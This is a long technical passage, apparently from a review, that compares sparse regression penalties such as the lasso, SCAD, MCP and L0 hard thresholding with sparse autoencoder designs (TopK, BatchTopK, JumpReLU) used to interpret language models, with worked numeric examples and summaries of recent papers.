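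They trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on two small language models, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello. In board games, researchers can list in advance the facts a good dictionary should capture, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each fact, they gave the latent that best detects it a score between 0 and 1. Their main measure, *coverage*, is the average of these scores over all facts.

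SAEs with p-annealing consistently beat those with a constant L1 penalty on coverage and on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. Their coverage was about the same as that of Gated SAEs, which need more compute. In chess, however, Gated SAEs better preserved the language model's predictions. The two methods reduced shrinkage by similar amounts, as measured by the relative reconstruction bias γ. Shrinkage also depended on the game, with γ at about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello.

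The best SAE of any type reached a coverage of 0.48 for the position of chess pieces and 0.52 for Othello. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.98 and 0.99. The activations therefore contained most of the information the SAEs missed, and removing the shrinkage didn't recover it.

Few recent SAEs rely on a concave penalty alone. Researchers now more often control directly which latents are active, with TopK, BatchTopK or learned thresholds. No published SAE seems to have been trained with a penalty called SCAD or MCP, although someone may have used an equivalent formula under another name.

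The ReLU in the usual SAE encoder is one reason to expect only limited gains from a better penalty. Under the square-root penalty with λ = 1, the best activation is zero for inputs below 1.5 and jumps to 1 just above, which a ReLU can't reproduce. If the ReLU reaches zero at 1.5 and gives the best value of 3.74 for an input of 4, it turns an input of 2.5 into 1.50 instead of 2.16. The MCP rule has no jump, but it bends twice, and a ReLU bends only once. In the running example, a ReLU encoder that follows the middle piece of the MCP rule would turn 4 into 4.5. Even with a well-chosen penalty, a ReLU encoder has to compromise between keeping weak inputs out and measuring stronger ones correctly.

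## Hard thresholding and L0 penalties

SCAD and MCP stop shrinking a coefficient once it is large enough, while the L0 penalty never shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

### From counting to a threshold

With orthogonal columns, the L0 problem splits into one problem per coefficient. Given the least-squares value a, the task is to choose the b that minimises

½(a − b)² + λ·[b ≠ 0],

where the bracket equals 1 if b is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Only two choices of b can be best. Every nonzero b has the same penalty, so the best of them is b = a, which has no error and a total of λ. The alternative is b = 0, with a total of ½a². Keeping the coefficient is better when ½a² exceeds λ, so the solution is

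b = a if |a| > √(2λ), and b = 0 otherwise.

This is hard thresholding with a threshold of √(2λ). In the running example with λ = 1, the threshold is about 1.41, so the L0 solution is 1.5, 2.5 and 4, the same as least squares. The smallest coefficient only just stays in, because dropping it would add 1.125 to the error and take 1 off the penalty. The three coefficients drop out when λ exceeds 1.125, 3.125 and 8, respectively.

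λ therefore scales differently under L1 and L0. If we change the units of y so that every least-squares coefficient doubles, λ must double under L1 to keep the same selection, but quadruple under L0. Two common criteria for choosing between regression models are L0 penalties of this form. When the noise has standard deviation 1, Akaike's information criterion corresponds to λ = 1 and the Bayesian information criterion to λ = ½ log n, where n is the number of observations. For n = 1,000, the Bayesian criterion has a threshold of about 2.6.

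### Best subset selection

When columns are correlated, each possible support, or set of predictors with nonzero coefficients, has its own least-squares fit. The L0 solution is the fit that minimises half the squared error plus λ times the number of predictors. *Best subset selection* usually fixes the number of predictors, k, and finds the support of that size with the smallest squared error. Any solution of the L0 problem with k predictors is also the best subset of size k.

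The example of three correlated predictors from earlier sections shows the advantage of an exact search. The first predictor is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. Those two have true coefficients of 2, and there is no noise.

| Number of predictors | Best support | Coefficients | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1 | the first | 2.4, 0, 0 | 1.12 |
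| 2 | the second and third | 0, 2, 2 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the totals are 4, 2.12 and 2, so the L0 solution is exactly the true coefficients. The lasso doesn't select the right support here at any penalty strength. But the L0 penalty still needs a suitable λ, because its solution contains only the irrelevant predictor when λ is between 1.12 and 2.88.

The best single predictor is also not part of the best pair, so forward stepwise selection, which adds one predictor at a time, would start with that irrelevant predictor and never remove it.

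### Iterative hard thresholding

*Iterative hard thresholding*, which Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies analysed in 2008, replaces the search over supports with a cheap update. Each round takes a step that improves the fit and then applies a hard threshold:

β ← H(β + μXᵀ(y − Xβ)),

where μ is the step size and H sets every entry of size √(2λμ) or less to zero. It is the proximal gradient algorithm for the lasso with hard instead of soft thresholding. Blumensath and Davies prove that it converges to a local minimum of the L0 objective if the steps are small enough. They also describe a version that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each round.

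With orthogonal columns and μ = 1, one round gives the exact solution. With correlated columns, the result can depend on the starting point. For the three correlated predictors with λ = 1 and μ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.89. If the algorithm starts from zero, the first step gives 0.96 for the irrelevant predictor and 0.8 for the other two, so only the irrelevant one survives. Its coefficient then grows to 2.4, and the other two never get above the threshold. If the algorithm starts from the lasso solution for λ = 1, which is 0.71 for the irrelevant predictor and 0.57 for the other two, all three coefficients survive the first round. The irrelevant one falls below the threshold in the seventh round, and the other two converge to 2. As with concave penalties, a convex method can supply a good starting point for a non-convex one.

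### The thresholded lasso

The *thresholded lasso* is another way to combine the two. It runs the lasso with a weak penalty, deletes the small coefficients, and optionally refits the rest by least squares.

In the running example, suppose again that the coefficient of 1.5 belongs to an irrelevant predictor. Removing it with the lasso alone requires λ = 1.5, which leaves 0, 1 and 2.5. With λ = 0.5, the lasso gives 1, 2 and 3.5, and deleting coefficients of 1 or less then leaves 0, 2 and 3.5. Both methods select the same predictors, but the second shrinks the two relevant coefficients by 0.5 instead of 1.5.

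The deletion step can also correct false selections that no single λ would prevent. If every lasso coefficient is within e of its true value, and every nonzero true coefficient is larger than 2e in absolute value, then deleting every coefficient of size e or less leaves exactly the true support. This requires accurate lasso estimates but not the irrepresentable condition. In the example with three correlated predictors, the lasso with λ = 0.5 gives coefficients of 0.36, 1.29 and 1.29. A cut at 0.75 leaves the correct two predictors, and refitting returns their true values.

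This only works if the lasso step uses a small penalty. With λ = 1, the false coefficient of 0.71 is the largest of the three, so no cut can remove it and keep the others. Lowering λ to 0.1 gives 0.07, 1.86 and 1.86, so any cut between 0.07 and 1.86 removes only the false coefficient. If the data are noisy, λ can't be too low, because the lasso then fits the noise and its errors grow again.

### Upward bias after selection

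Hard thresholding leaves the surviving values unchanged, so it is approximately unbiased for coefficients far above the threshold. Near the threshold, a coefficient is more likely to survive when the noise has pushed it up, so the surviving values are too large on average. For example, if the true value is 1 and the threshold is 2, every positive value that survives is at least twice the true value.

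The table below gives averages for normal noise with standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 2. Soft thresholding keeps the coefficient in the same datasets as hard thresholding, but subtracts 2 from each positive value it keeps.

| True β | How often selected | Hard: average when selected | Soft: average when selected | Hard: average over all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.48 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
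| 2 | 50% | 2.80 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 | 1.29 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.06 | 2.06 | 3.96 |
| 6 | almost always | 6.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Hard thresholding's estimates of a moderate coefficient are thus too small on average across all datasets, because many of them are zero, but too large on average across the datasets in which it selects the coefficient. The second bias is the relevant one for someone who reports only the selected predictors.

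Shrinkage partly offsets this selection effect. For true values below about 1.7, soft thresholding leaves the selected values closer to the truth on average than hard thresholding does. Refitting by least squares on the same data doesn't help, because with orthogonal columns it gives the hard-thresholded values. Estimating the selected coefficients on fresh data removes the upward bias, because the new noise didn't affect the selection.

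### Small changes that flip a coefficient

Leo Breiman argued in 1996 that subset selection is unstable and that ridge regression is stable. Robert Tibshirani also objected to subset selection because it is unstable.

In the running example with λ = 1, the smallest coefficient is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.41. Suppose the true value is 1.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The true value is then 7.5 standard deviations from zero, so any reasonable test would detect it. The L0 penalty still drops it in about a third of datasets.

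Breiman's remedy was to fit the model to many slightly altered copies of the data and average the results. For example, suppose we repeatedly add noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the least-squares value, apply hard thresholding each time, and average the results. An original value of 1.5 then becomes about 1.07 and 1.4 becomes about 0.74, whereas hard thresholding alone gives 1.5 and 0. Averaging removes the sudden drop, but it also shrinks coefficients that hard thresholding would leave unchanged and no longer sets small ones exactly to zero.

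### Activation functions as penalties

In an SAE, a rule for setting activations to zero takes the form of an activation function, which the encoder applies to its raw outputs, or *pre-activations*. Zhu and colleagues show that the three main choices each correspond to a penalty or constraint on a non-negative code. Each function gives the exact result of the single proximal gradient step that earlier produced the ReLU encoder:

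| Restriction on the code | Activation function | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | ReLU after subtracting λ | 0.5, 1.5, 4 − 1 = 3 |
| L0 penalty | JumpReLU: keep values of at least √(2λ) unchanged | 1.5, 2.5, 4 |
| At most k nonzero entries | TopK: keep the k largest values unchanged | 0, 2.5, 4 for k = 2 |

One step solves the problem when the dictionary vectors are orthogonal, but it does not account for interactions between latents when the vectors overlap. Suppose two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the input is 4 times the first. The pre-activations are 4 and 2.4, and with λ = 1, JumpReLU keeps both. The reconstruction therefore contains an unwanted 2.4 times the second vector. The exact L0 solution uses only the first vector, and two further rounds of iterative hard thresholding with a step size of ½ would switch the second latent off.

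TopK can also miss the best subset of size k. In the example with three correlated predictors, the inner products with the response are 2.4, 2 and 2. With k = 2, TopK therefore keeps the irrelevant first predictor and only one of the relevant ones, although the two relevant predictors together would fit the response perfectly.

A trained encoder can do better than this with its learned weights. With only three linearly independent vectors, the right weights would produce 0, 2 and 2 directly. But an SAE usually has far more latents than its input has dimensions, so no linear map can cancel every overlap. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding more steps, which would make the encoder a multilayer network and require more computation.

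They also argue that the match explains why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU, since an ordinary ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty that has shrunk to zero. This is only part of the explanation, because the activation function doesn't determine the penalty in the training loss. For example, a Gated SAE whose gate and magnitude share encoder directions computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE but trains with an L1 penalty on the gate.

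In regression, hard thresholding keeps large negative values as well as large positive ones. Zhu and colleagues propose *AbsTopK*, an SAE that likewise keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so that one latent can represent two opposite concepts. In one of their examples, a latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". In their tests on four language models, AbsTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU. Those two methods already leave the selected values unchanged, so AbsTopK allows negative values but does not reduce shrinkage further.

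### TopK and its forerunners

Both kinds of hard selection appeared in autoencoders about ten years before researchers applied them to language models. Makhzani and Frey's *k-sparse autoencoder* of 2013 kept the k largest hidden activations. In 2014, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger proposed a *thresholded rectifier*, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They argued that the hidden units in an ordinary autoencoder have two conflicting roles, because they must represent the input while their negative encoder offsets keep the code sparse. Their argument is close to the later explanation of why L1-trained SAEs combine selection and estimation badly.

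Gao and colleagues applied the k-sparse autoencoder to language models as the TopK SAE. Its loss is just the squared reconstruction error. The selection changes abruptly when one latent replaces another in the top k, but for almost every input, a tiny change in the weights leaves the same k latents selected. Training can therefore treat the selection as fixed at each step and compute ordinary gradients for the selected latents. The other latents receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, which is one reason many of them can die.

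On activations from GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at the same number of active latents and about as well as Gated SAEs. Their advantage over ReLU SAEs grew with the number of latents. At a similar sparsity, simple text patterns derived from examples of a latent's activity also covered over 1.5 times as large a share of its activations in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that TopK produces fewer spurious activations.

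The refitting test by Gao and colleagues found no systematic shrinkage in TopK SAEs, but it can't detect upward bias after selection. The test fits the latent values to the same input that led the encoder to select those latents, so the refitted values would contain the same error.

TopK also trains the SAE for a single sparsity level. Keeping slightly more than k latents after training still lowers the reconstruction error, but keeping many more raises it substantially. Adding a second reconstruction error to the loss, computed with 4k latents and weighted by one eighth, fixes this but makes results at k slightly worse. More fundamentally, TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complex the token is. Gao and colleagues suspect that constraining only the average number would be better.

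### One budget for the whole batch

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) constrain the average number of active latents per token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations in the whole batch. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with pre-activations of 1.5, 2.5 and 4 and the other with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. TopK keeps the two largest for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are all three from the first token and 0.9 from the second.

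As in TopK, training computes gradients only for the selected latents. But a token's code now depends on the other tokens in its batch, which would be awkward when people use the SAE. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold for all latents. They set it to the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. This makes BatchTopK more like an L0 penalty than TopK is, because an L0 penalty with the same λ for every token also applies one threshold and lets the number of nonzero entries vary. TopK is more like best subset selection with a fixed k.

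In BatchTopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token, with very few on the marker that opens each text. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 or 64.

### Learning the thresholds

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduces the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own threshold θ, learned with an L0 penalty. Unlike a ReLU encoder, it can remove weak interference without lowering strong activations.

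Like the gate in a Gated SAE, the threshold θ is hard to train because its gradient on any single token is almost always zero. But over many tokens, some pre-activations lie close to the threshold, so the average loss changes smoothly with θ.

To see how, suppose θ rises slightly. The only tokens affected are those whose pre-activations were just above θ. Each one loses an active latent, which takes λ off the penalty. If the latent overlaps with no others and has a unit decoder column, the squared error on that token rises by θ². The average loss therefore changes at the rate

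(θ² − λ) · p(θ),

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, or roughly how often they fall close to it. This rate is negative below θ = √λ and positive above it, so training moves the threshold towards √λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't halve the squared error. With the ½ restored, the result is √(2λ), the same threshold as in the derivation for one coefficient. When latents overlap, the average change in error from switching the latent off takes the place of θ².

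They estimate this rate from each batch, using only the tokens whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Too narrow a window contains too few tokens and makes the estimate noisy, while too wide a window includes tokens that a small change in θ wouldn't affect. They implement this estimate as a *straight-through estimator*, a standard method that replaces the missing derivative of a jump with an artificial one during training. The penalty trains only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone, as in a TopK SAE.

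The researchers compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs preserved the language model's predictions better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Five human raters judged 405 latents and found the three types about equally interpretable. Latents that are active on over 10% of tokens tend to be harder to interpret. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of these than Gated SAEs did, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over earlier methods.

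Bussmann and colleagues reached a slightly different ranking. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU in both reconstruction and the language model's loss at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better but preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16. They trained JumpReLU with only three penalty strengths per model, chosen to give roughly the right sparsity, so small differences may reflect tuning. In both papers, the new method did well, but its developers had retrained the existing methods themselves for the comparison. The evidence that all these methods beat the standard L1 SAE is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them.

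BatchTopK is easier to set up, because k directly gives the average number of active latents, while finding the right λ for JumpReLU takes several training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a way around this, which replaces the L0 penalty with

λ(‖z‖₀/target − 1)².

This penalises having more or fewer active latents than a chosen target. The straight-through estimator makes it trainable, as it does for the ordinary L0 penalty.

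### A mild penalty followed by a cut

SAE researchers have also found a close counterpart of the thresholded lasso. Gao and colleagues replaced the activation function of trained ReLU SAEs with either a fixed threshold or TopK. They report that training with a low L1 penalty and then deleting weak activations is sometimes better than reaching the same sparsity with a higher penalty. Nanda and colleagues independently found the same in 2024.

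One likely reason is that the cut adds sparsity without adding shrinkage, as in the running example. Weaker shrinkage may not be the only reason for the improvement, because an SAE's penalty also affects the decoder vectors during training, so the two approaches lead to different dictionaries. The procedure keeps the shrinkage from the mild penalty, as the thresholded lasso does without refitting.

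For these ReLU SAEs, applying a fixed threshold after training worked as well as applying TopK. For SAEs trained with TopK, the two methods gave the same results only when the researchers kept fewer latents than in training. When they kept more, the fixed threshold did worse.

In a toy experiment, Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compared L1 with TopK, a form of hard selection, without correcting the activations. The SAEs had 128 latents and were trained on a small artificial network that represents 32 features in eight dimensions. With about four active latents, the squared error was 0.014 for L1 and 0.011 for TopK. With roughly eight or nine, it was 0.0052 for L1 and 0.0006 for TopK. For the SAEs with about four active latents, recomputing the activations without changing which latents were active raised them by 22.5% on average for L1 and left the average unchanged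 for TopK.

It also cut the squared error by 91% for L1 and 65% for TopK. If these percentages apply to the errors above, L1 would end up with a lower error than TopK, whereas Gao and colleagues found that TopK kept its lead after the same correction. The toy result is therefore good evidence of shrinkage but poor evidence that TopK selects better latents. Bal's counts of recovered features are too unstable to show which method selects better. One TopK setting recovered 11% of the well-represented features in the first experiment and 18 of 22 after retraining with a more reproducible procedure.

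### What recent SAEs use

The large public releases of 2025 and 2026 use hard selection. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The training combined a quadratic L0 penalty with a second penalty that discourages latents from activating too often, which addresses the main weakness of the original JumpReLU SAEs.

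Researchers at Alibaba made a similar choice for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use JumpReLU with a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token because, they say, it slightly outperformed Gated and TopK SAEs in earlier work. They also compare five public releases. Llama Scope (2024) and Qwen-Scope (2026), which covers the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, use TopK, and none of the five uses an ordinary ReLU with an L1 penalty. Anthropic's newer setup also has a learned threshold for each latent.

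Researchers still use plain L1. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the standard L1 SAE is "now used mainly as a baseline", although they still list it among the variants applied to attention-layer outputs. They also caution that when a new method beats this baseline, part of the improvement may come from removing shrinkage rather than from a better dictionary. The Gated SAE also keeps an L1 penalty on its gate.

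## What carries over from regression to learned dictionaries

The calculation of how much the L1 penalty shrinks a coefficient carries over to SAEs almost unchanged. It compares the lasso with least squares on the same columns, so it doesn't require knowing the true coefficients. But the theorems about the corrections assume that the columns come with the data, that a solver finds the exact minimum, that true coefficients exist and the sample can grow, and usually that the columns don't overlap too much. An SAE violates each of these assumptions to some extent.

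### Directions learned under the penalty

Regression takes the columns of X from the data, but an SAE learns its decoder columns by minimising the penalised loss, so the penalty can distort their directions as well as shrink the coefficients.

Suppose two orthogonal features, each of strength 4, sometimes occur together, and λ = 1. With one decoder column on each feature, a token containing both gets activations of 3 and 3. Its loss is 7, of which the penalty contributes 6. If the columns tilt towards each other until their cosine similarity is 0.2, the best activations for this token fall to 2.8 each and its loss falls to 6.5. The loss for a token with only one feature rises from 3.50 to 3.56. The tilt therefore lowers the average loss if there is at least one token with both features for about every nine with only one. Smaller tilts lower the average loss even when tokens with both features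 are rarer, because the decrease for those tokens is proportional to the tilt, while the increase for tokens with one feature is proportional to its square.

An L0 penalty gives no incentive to tilt the columns, because the untilted columns already reproduce every token exactly and tilting them doesn't reduce the number of active latents. If the SAE can also adjust its decoder offset, the L1 penalty tilts columns towards each other only when their features occur together more often than they would by chance.

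It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that correcting the magnitudes of a standard SAE left most of the gap between it and the Gated SAE. This suggests that the standard SAE had learned worse directions, but the two differed in their encoder directions as well as their decoder directions, so the dictionary may not explain all of the remaining gap. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) offers some evidence that the choice of penalty matters little for the dictionary. It compares dictionaries learned from image patches with an L1 penalty and with three alternatives, including hard thresholding. When the dictionaries were fixed and swapped between methods, each method had about the same reconstruction error and distribution of activity whichever dictionary it used. The penalty did affect the codes, which were sparser with the three alternatives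 than with L1 at the same error.

L1 training also has an advantage in reproducibility. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B from different random starting points. Among the most strongly activating latents, L1 SAEs agreed on more directions across runs than TopK SAEs did, although reproducible directions can still be tilted.

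### One pass instead of a solver

Lasso theory describes the exact minimum of the objective, whereas an SAE encoder performs *amortised inference*, in which a network learns one function that produces the codes for all inputs. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), researchers had used networks this way for L1 sparse coding by 2010. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best ones.

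Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why the gap arises. Suppose at most two features are active and their strengths can't be negative. Every input then lies on one of the vectors or between two of them, so it has exactly one valid code, and a solver can find it. An encoder that takes inner products and applies a ReLU gives the correct code for the first vector, (1, 0, 0). But the sum of the first two vectors has inner products of ½, ½ and −1 with the three vectors, so the encoder returns (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Doubling the encoder weights corrects the code for the sum but makes the code for a single feature twice as large as it should be.

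O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that no choice of weights avoids this problem when there are more features than input dimensions and at least two features can be active together. Suppose an encoder recovered every valid code correctly. When one feature is active alone, its latent's pre-activation must be correct and all the others must be zero or negative. When two features are active together, their pre-activations add up and both active latents must still be correct, so neither feature can contribute to the other's latent. This holds for every pair, so the N × N table of pre-activations for N features must be diagonal, with rank N. But inputs with M dimensions can only produce a table of rank M or less, and M is smaller than N.

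The theorem covers cases where a solver could recover every code, so the limitation lies in the encoder. But it is a worst-case result and shows only that the encoder gets some codes wrong. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier theorems in which a one-layer encoder that starts close to the true dictionary finds the right support for most randomly drawn codes. An encoder with several layers can avoid this limitation.

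To measure the gap, they generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. When the methods learned both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding with an iterative solver produced codes that had an over 10% higher correlation with the true codes than the SAE's did. When the true dictionary was given, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising each code separately, starting from the SAE's output, scored highest. These scores are a poor measure of shrinkage, because multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change a correlation.

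O'Neill and colleagues also trained an SAE, an encoder with a hidden layer, and an iterative solver on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents each. The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). To test interpretability, GPT-4o wrote explanations of latents and a second instance used them to predict activations. The median score was 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the SAE. The iterative solver also scored about 0.6, so a more accurate solver did not necessarily give more interpretable latents, though O'Neill and colleagues attribute its score to poor tuning.

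Closing the amortisation gap would not remove the shrinkage. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every input. Under an L1 penalty, even the optimal code has coefficients that are too small, so a perfect encoder would return 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in the running example.

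### A single vector and no known code

The oracle property describes how an estimator behaves as the number of observations grows while the true coefficients stay fixed. In an SAE, each token's code is observed through only one activation vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, and training on other tokens adds no further observations of that code.

Chaudhry and colleagues point out that compressed sensing treats the sparsity level as an unknown property of the data, whereas interpretability researchers choose it to balance reconstruction against ease of interpretation. The right number of active latents therefore depends partly on the researcher's goals.

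Even if a true code exists, the activation vector may not contain enough information to recover it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same three vectors at 120 degrees. The true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and an encoder with no offset and no L1 penalty in its loss returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Because the three vectors sum to zero, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same input. No method could tell the two codes apart from this input, and any method that prefers sparse codes would choose the second. The paper attributes the whole error to the SAE, but the amortisation gap accounts only for the further drop from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.

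The true code that an SAE assumes may also not exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions but doesn't establish that any of them are the model's features. It mentions a counting task in which the model's representation was a curve, which dictionary vectors can only split into pieces. An SAE still returns a reconstruction in such cases, so a low reconstruction error doesn't confirm its assumptions.

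### Overlapping dictionary vectors

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that efficient sparse-coding algorithms succeed when the inner products between dictionary vectors are uniformly small. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two dictionary vectors. If (2s − 1)μ is below 1, the irrepresentable condition holds for every set of s active latents, so overlap alone can't make the lasso select a wrong latent.

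A classical result called the Welch bound implies that a dictionary of 131,072 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size Chaudhry and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B, has a coherence of at least 0.015. Even an ideal dictionary of this size would therefore guarantee correct selection for only about 33 active latents. With about 32 active latents, the dictionary trained with the adaptive elastic net had a coherence of 0.585, which guarantees correct selection for only one active latent at a time. The TopK dictionary has no guarantee because it contains duplicate vectors.

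Chaudhry and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that overcomplete dictionaries for language models "necessarily" violate the irrepresentable condition. The condition depends on which latents are active, so it can hold even when the coherence guarantee, which considers the worst set, does not apply. Suppose the dictionary vectors pointed in random directions and 32 latents were active. By the rough calculation used earlier for shrinkage noise, the quantity that must stay below 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 across the inactive latents. Even the largest of 131,072 such values would be around 0.4, so the condition would usually hold, although the dictionary has 32 times as many vectors as dimensions. Clusters of similar vectors, which training does produce, are a bigger threat to the condition than the number of vectors.

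TopK replaces the L1 penalty with hard selection, which avoids shrinking the selected coefficients, but strong overlap between dictionary vectors still makes it hard to know which coefficients to select. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK and the adaptive elastic net, both without a method for reviving dead latents, on synthetic data whose true dictionary vectors had an expected cosine similarity of 0.9. They found that 97.7% of latents were dead in TopK with 16 active, compared with 40.9% in the adaptive elastic net.

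### Low activations without an L1 penalty

Several years before SAE researchers found that activations were too small, other researchers found the same problem in learned sparse coders whose training didn't penalise the size of the codes. These networks were versions of *LISTA*, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010. Each layer imitates one step of a lasso solver but has learned weights and thresholds. Training usually minimises the distance to known true codes, so it doesn't use the L1 penalty directly.

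*Sparse Coding with Gated Learned ISTA* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the thresholds alone can make the codes too small. Suppose two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, only one feature is active at a time, and strengths go up to 4. An input of 4 times the first vector has inner products of 4 and 2.4 with the two vectors. If the encoder uses the dictionary vectors as its weights, its threshold must be at least 2.4 to keep the second latent off. Subtracting 2.4 leaves the first activation at 1.6. Later layers can have lower thresholds because less of the input remains unexplained, so the next two estimates rise to 2.56 and 3.14. Wu and colleagues prove that under such thresholds, no active entry exceeds its true size at any layer. An SAE has only one layer, so it can't recover the difference in later steps, though it can partly compensate with larger weights.

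Their remedy, *gain gates*, multiplies each entry by a factor of at least one before passing it to the next layer. In one version, the amount by which the factor exceeds one is proportional to the previous threshold divided by the entry's size. This adds nearly the same amount to weak and strong entries, which is the reverse of soft thresholding. But it also enlarges entries that should have been zero. Wu and colleagues found that this version could make results worse in the early layers, where false activations are more common, so they used it only in the later ones. The gate in a Gated SAE has a similar name but only switches latents on or off.

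A study that fine-tuned SAEs on Pythia-70m suggested *regression dilution* as another possible cause. In ordinary regression, noise in a predictor lowers its estimated coefficient. In an SAE, the noise comes from other features that overlap with a latent's encoder direction. The effect should be largest for rare features, because other features cause a larger share of their latents' activations.

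Suppose a feature has strength 4, and other features cause a false reading of 2 on 1% of tokens. To keep the example simple, let the SAE adjust only a factor that multiplies every reading. Least squares, with no penalty, then gives:

| How often the feature occurs | Best factor | Activation when the feature is present |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| 1% of tokens | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% of tokens | 0.29 | 1.1 |

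A learned offset would help by removing weak false readings, but it can't remove those that are as strong as the feature itself.

But regression dilution doesn't explain what the researchers measured. They expected it to have no effect on the learned corrections, because it arises in the encoder, which they had frozen. In the one-feature calculation, frequency had no effect either. Yet in layer 5, the correlation between a latent's learned scale factor and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.786, or 0.652 after they controlled for activation strength. The sign is also wrong, because dilution makes rare latents too small, not frequent ones. Dilution may well occur in SAEs, but the link between frequency and shrinkage remains unexplained.

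### What recovery theorems for SAEs assume

Recent theoretical work gives conditions under which an SAE finds the true directions, if they exist. Cui and colleagues study SAEs without offsets or an L1 penalty and assume that the inner products between different features are zero or negative. They prove full recovery in the limit where features become so rare that a token almost never contains more than one. This limit removes interference between features, and with it the cases that make sparse coding difficult.

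Chen and colleagues allow several active features per token. They model each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few feature vectors with non-negative weights, and prove two results. The first concerns *identifiability*, meaning whether the data determine the features at all. It requires the following:

- the number of features per token stays bounded as the total number of features n grows;
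- a feature is reasonably strong on average when it occurs;
- different feature vectors are nearly orthogonal;
- among the tokens that contain one feature, the share that also contains any other given feature is far below 1/√n.

Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reproduce the same data have nearly the same directions, except that one may split a feature into several.

The last condition is hard to meet. With 65,536 features, 1/√n is about 0.4%, and related concepts in text surely occur together more often than that. The condition also seems to matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where 1/√n is about 6%, the share of recovered features dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

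The second result is that a particular training algorithm finds the features. It starts from many random latents, each with a fixed negative offset, and updates their directions by gradient descent. The proof assumes feature vectors with independent normal entries, a smooth version of the ReLU, features that occur about equally often, and a decoder output so small that latents don't influence each other during training. Under these conditions, every feature ends up with at least one latent pointing almost exactly in its direction.

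Chen and colleagues' theory treats latents as independent, so nothing in it stops many of them from learning the same feature. The number of latents it requires can therefore grow exponentially with the number of features per token, whereas the simulations needed at most three per feature. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between latents.

Chen and colleagues aim to recover only the directions of the features, because a long feature vector with small weights and a short one with large weights can produce the same data. Their two theorems are therefore relevant to whether a learned dictionary is right, but neither has a counterpart to the oracle property's claim about the size of the coefficients.

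### Which papers cite the statistical methods

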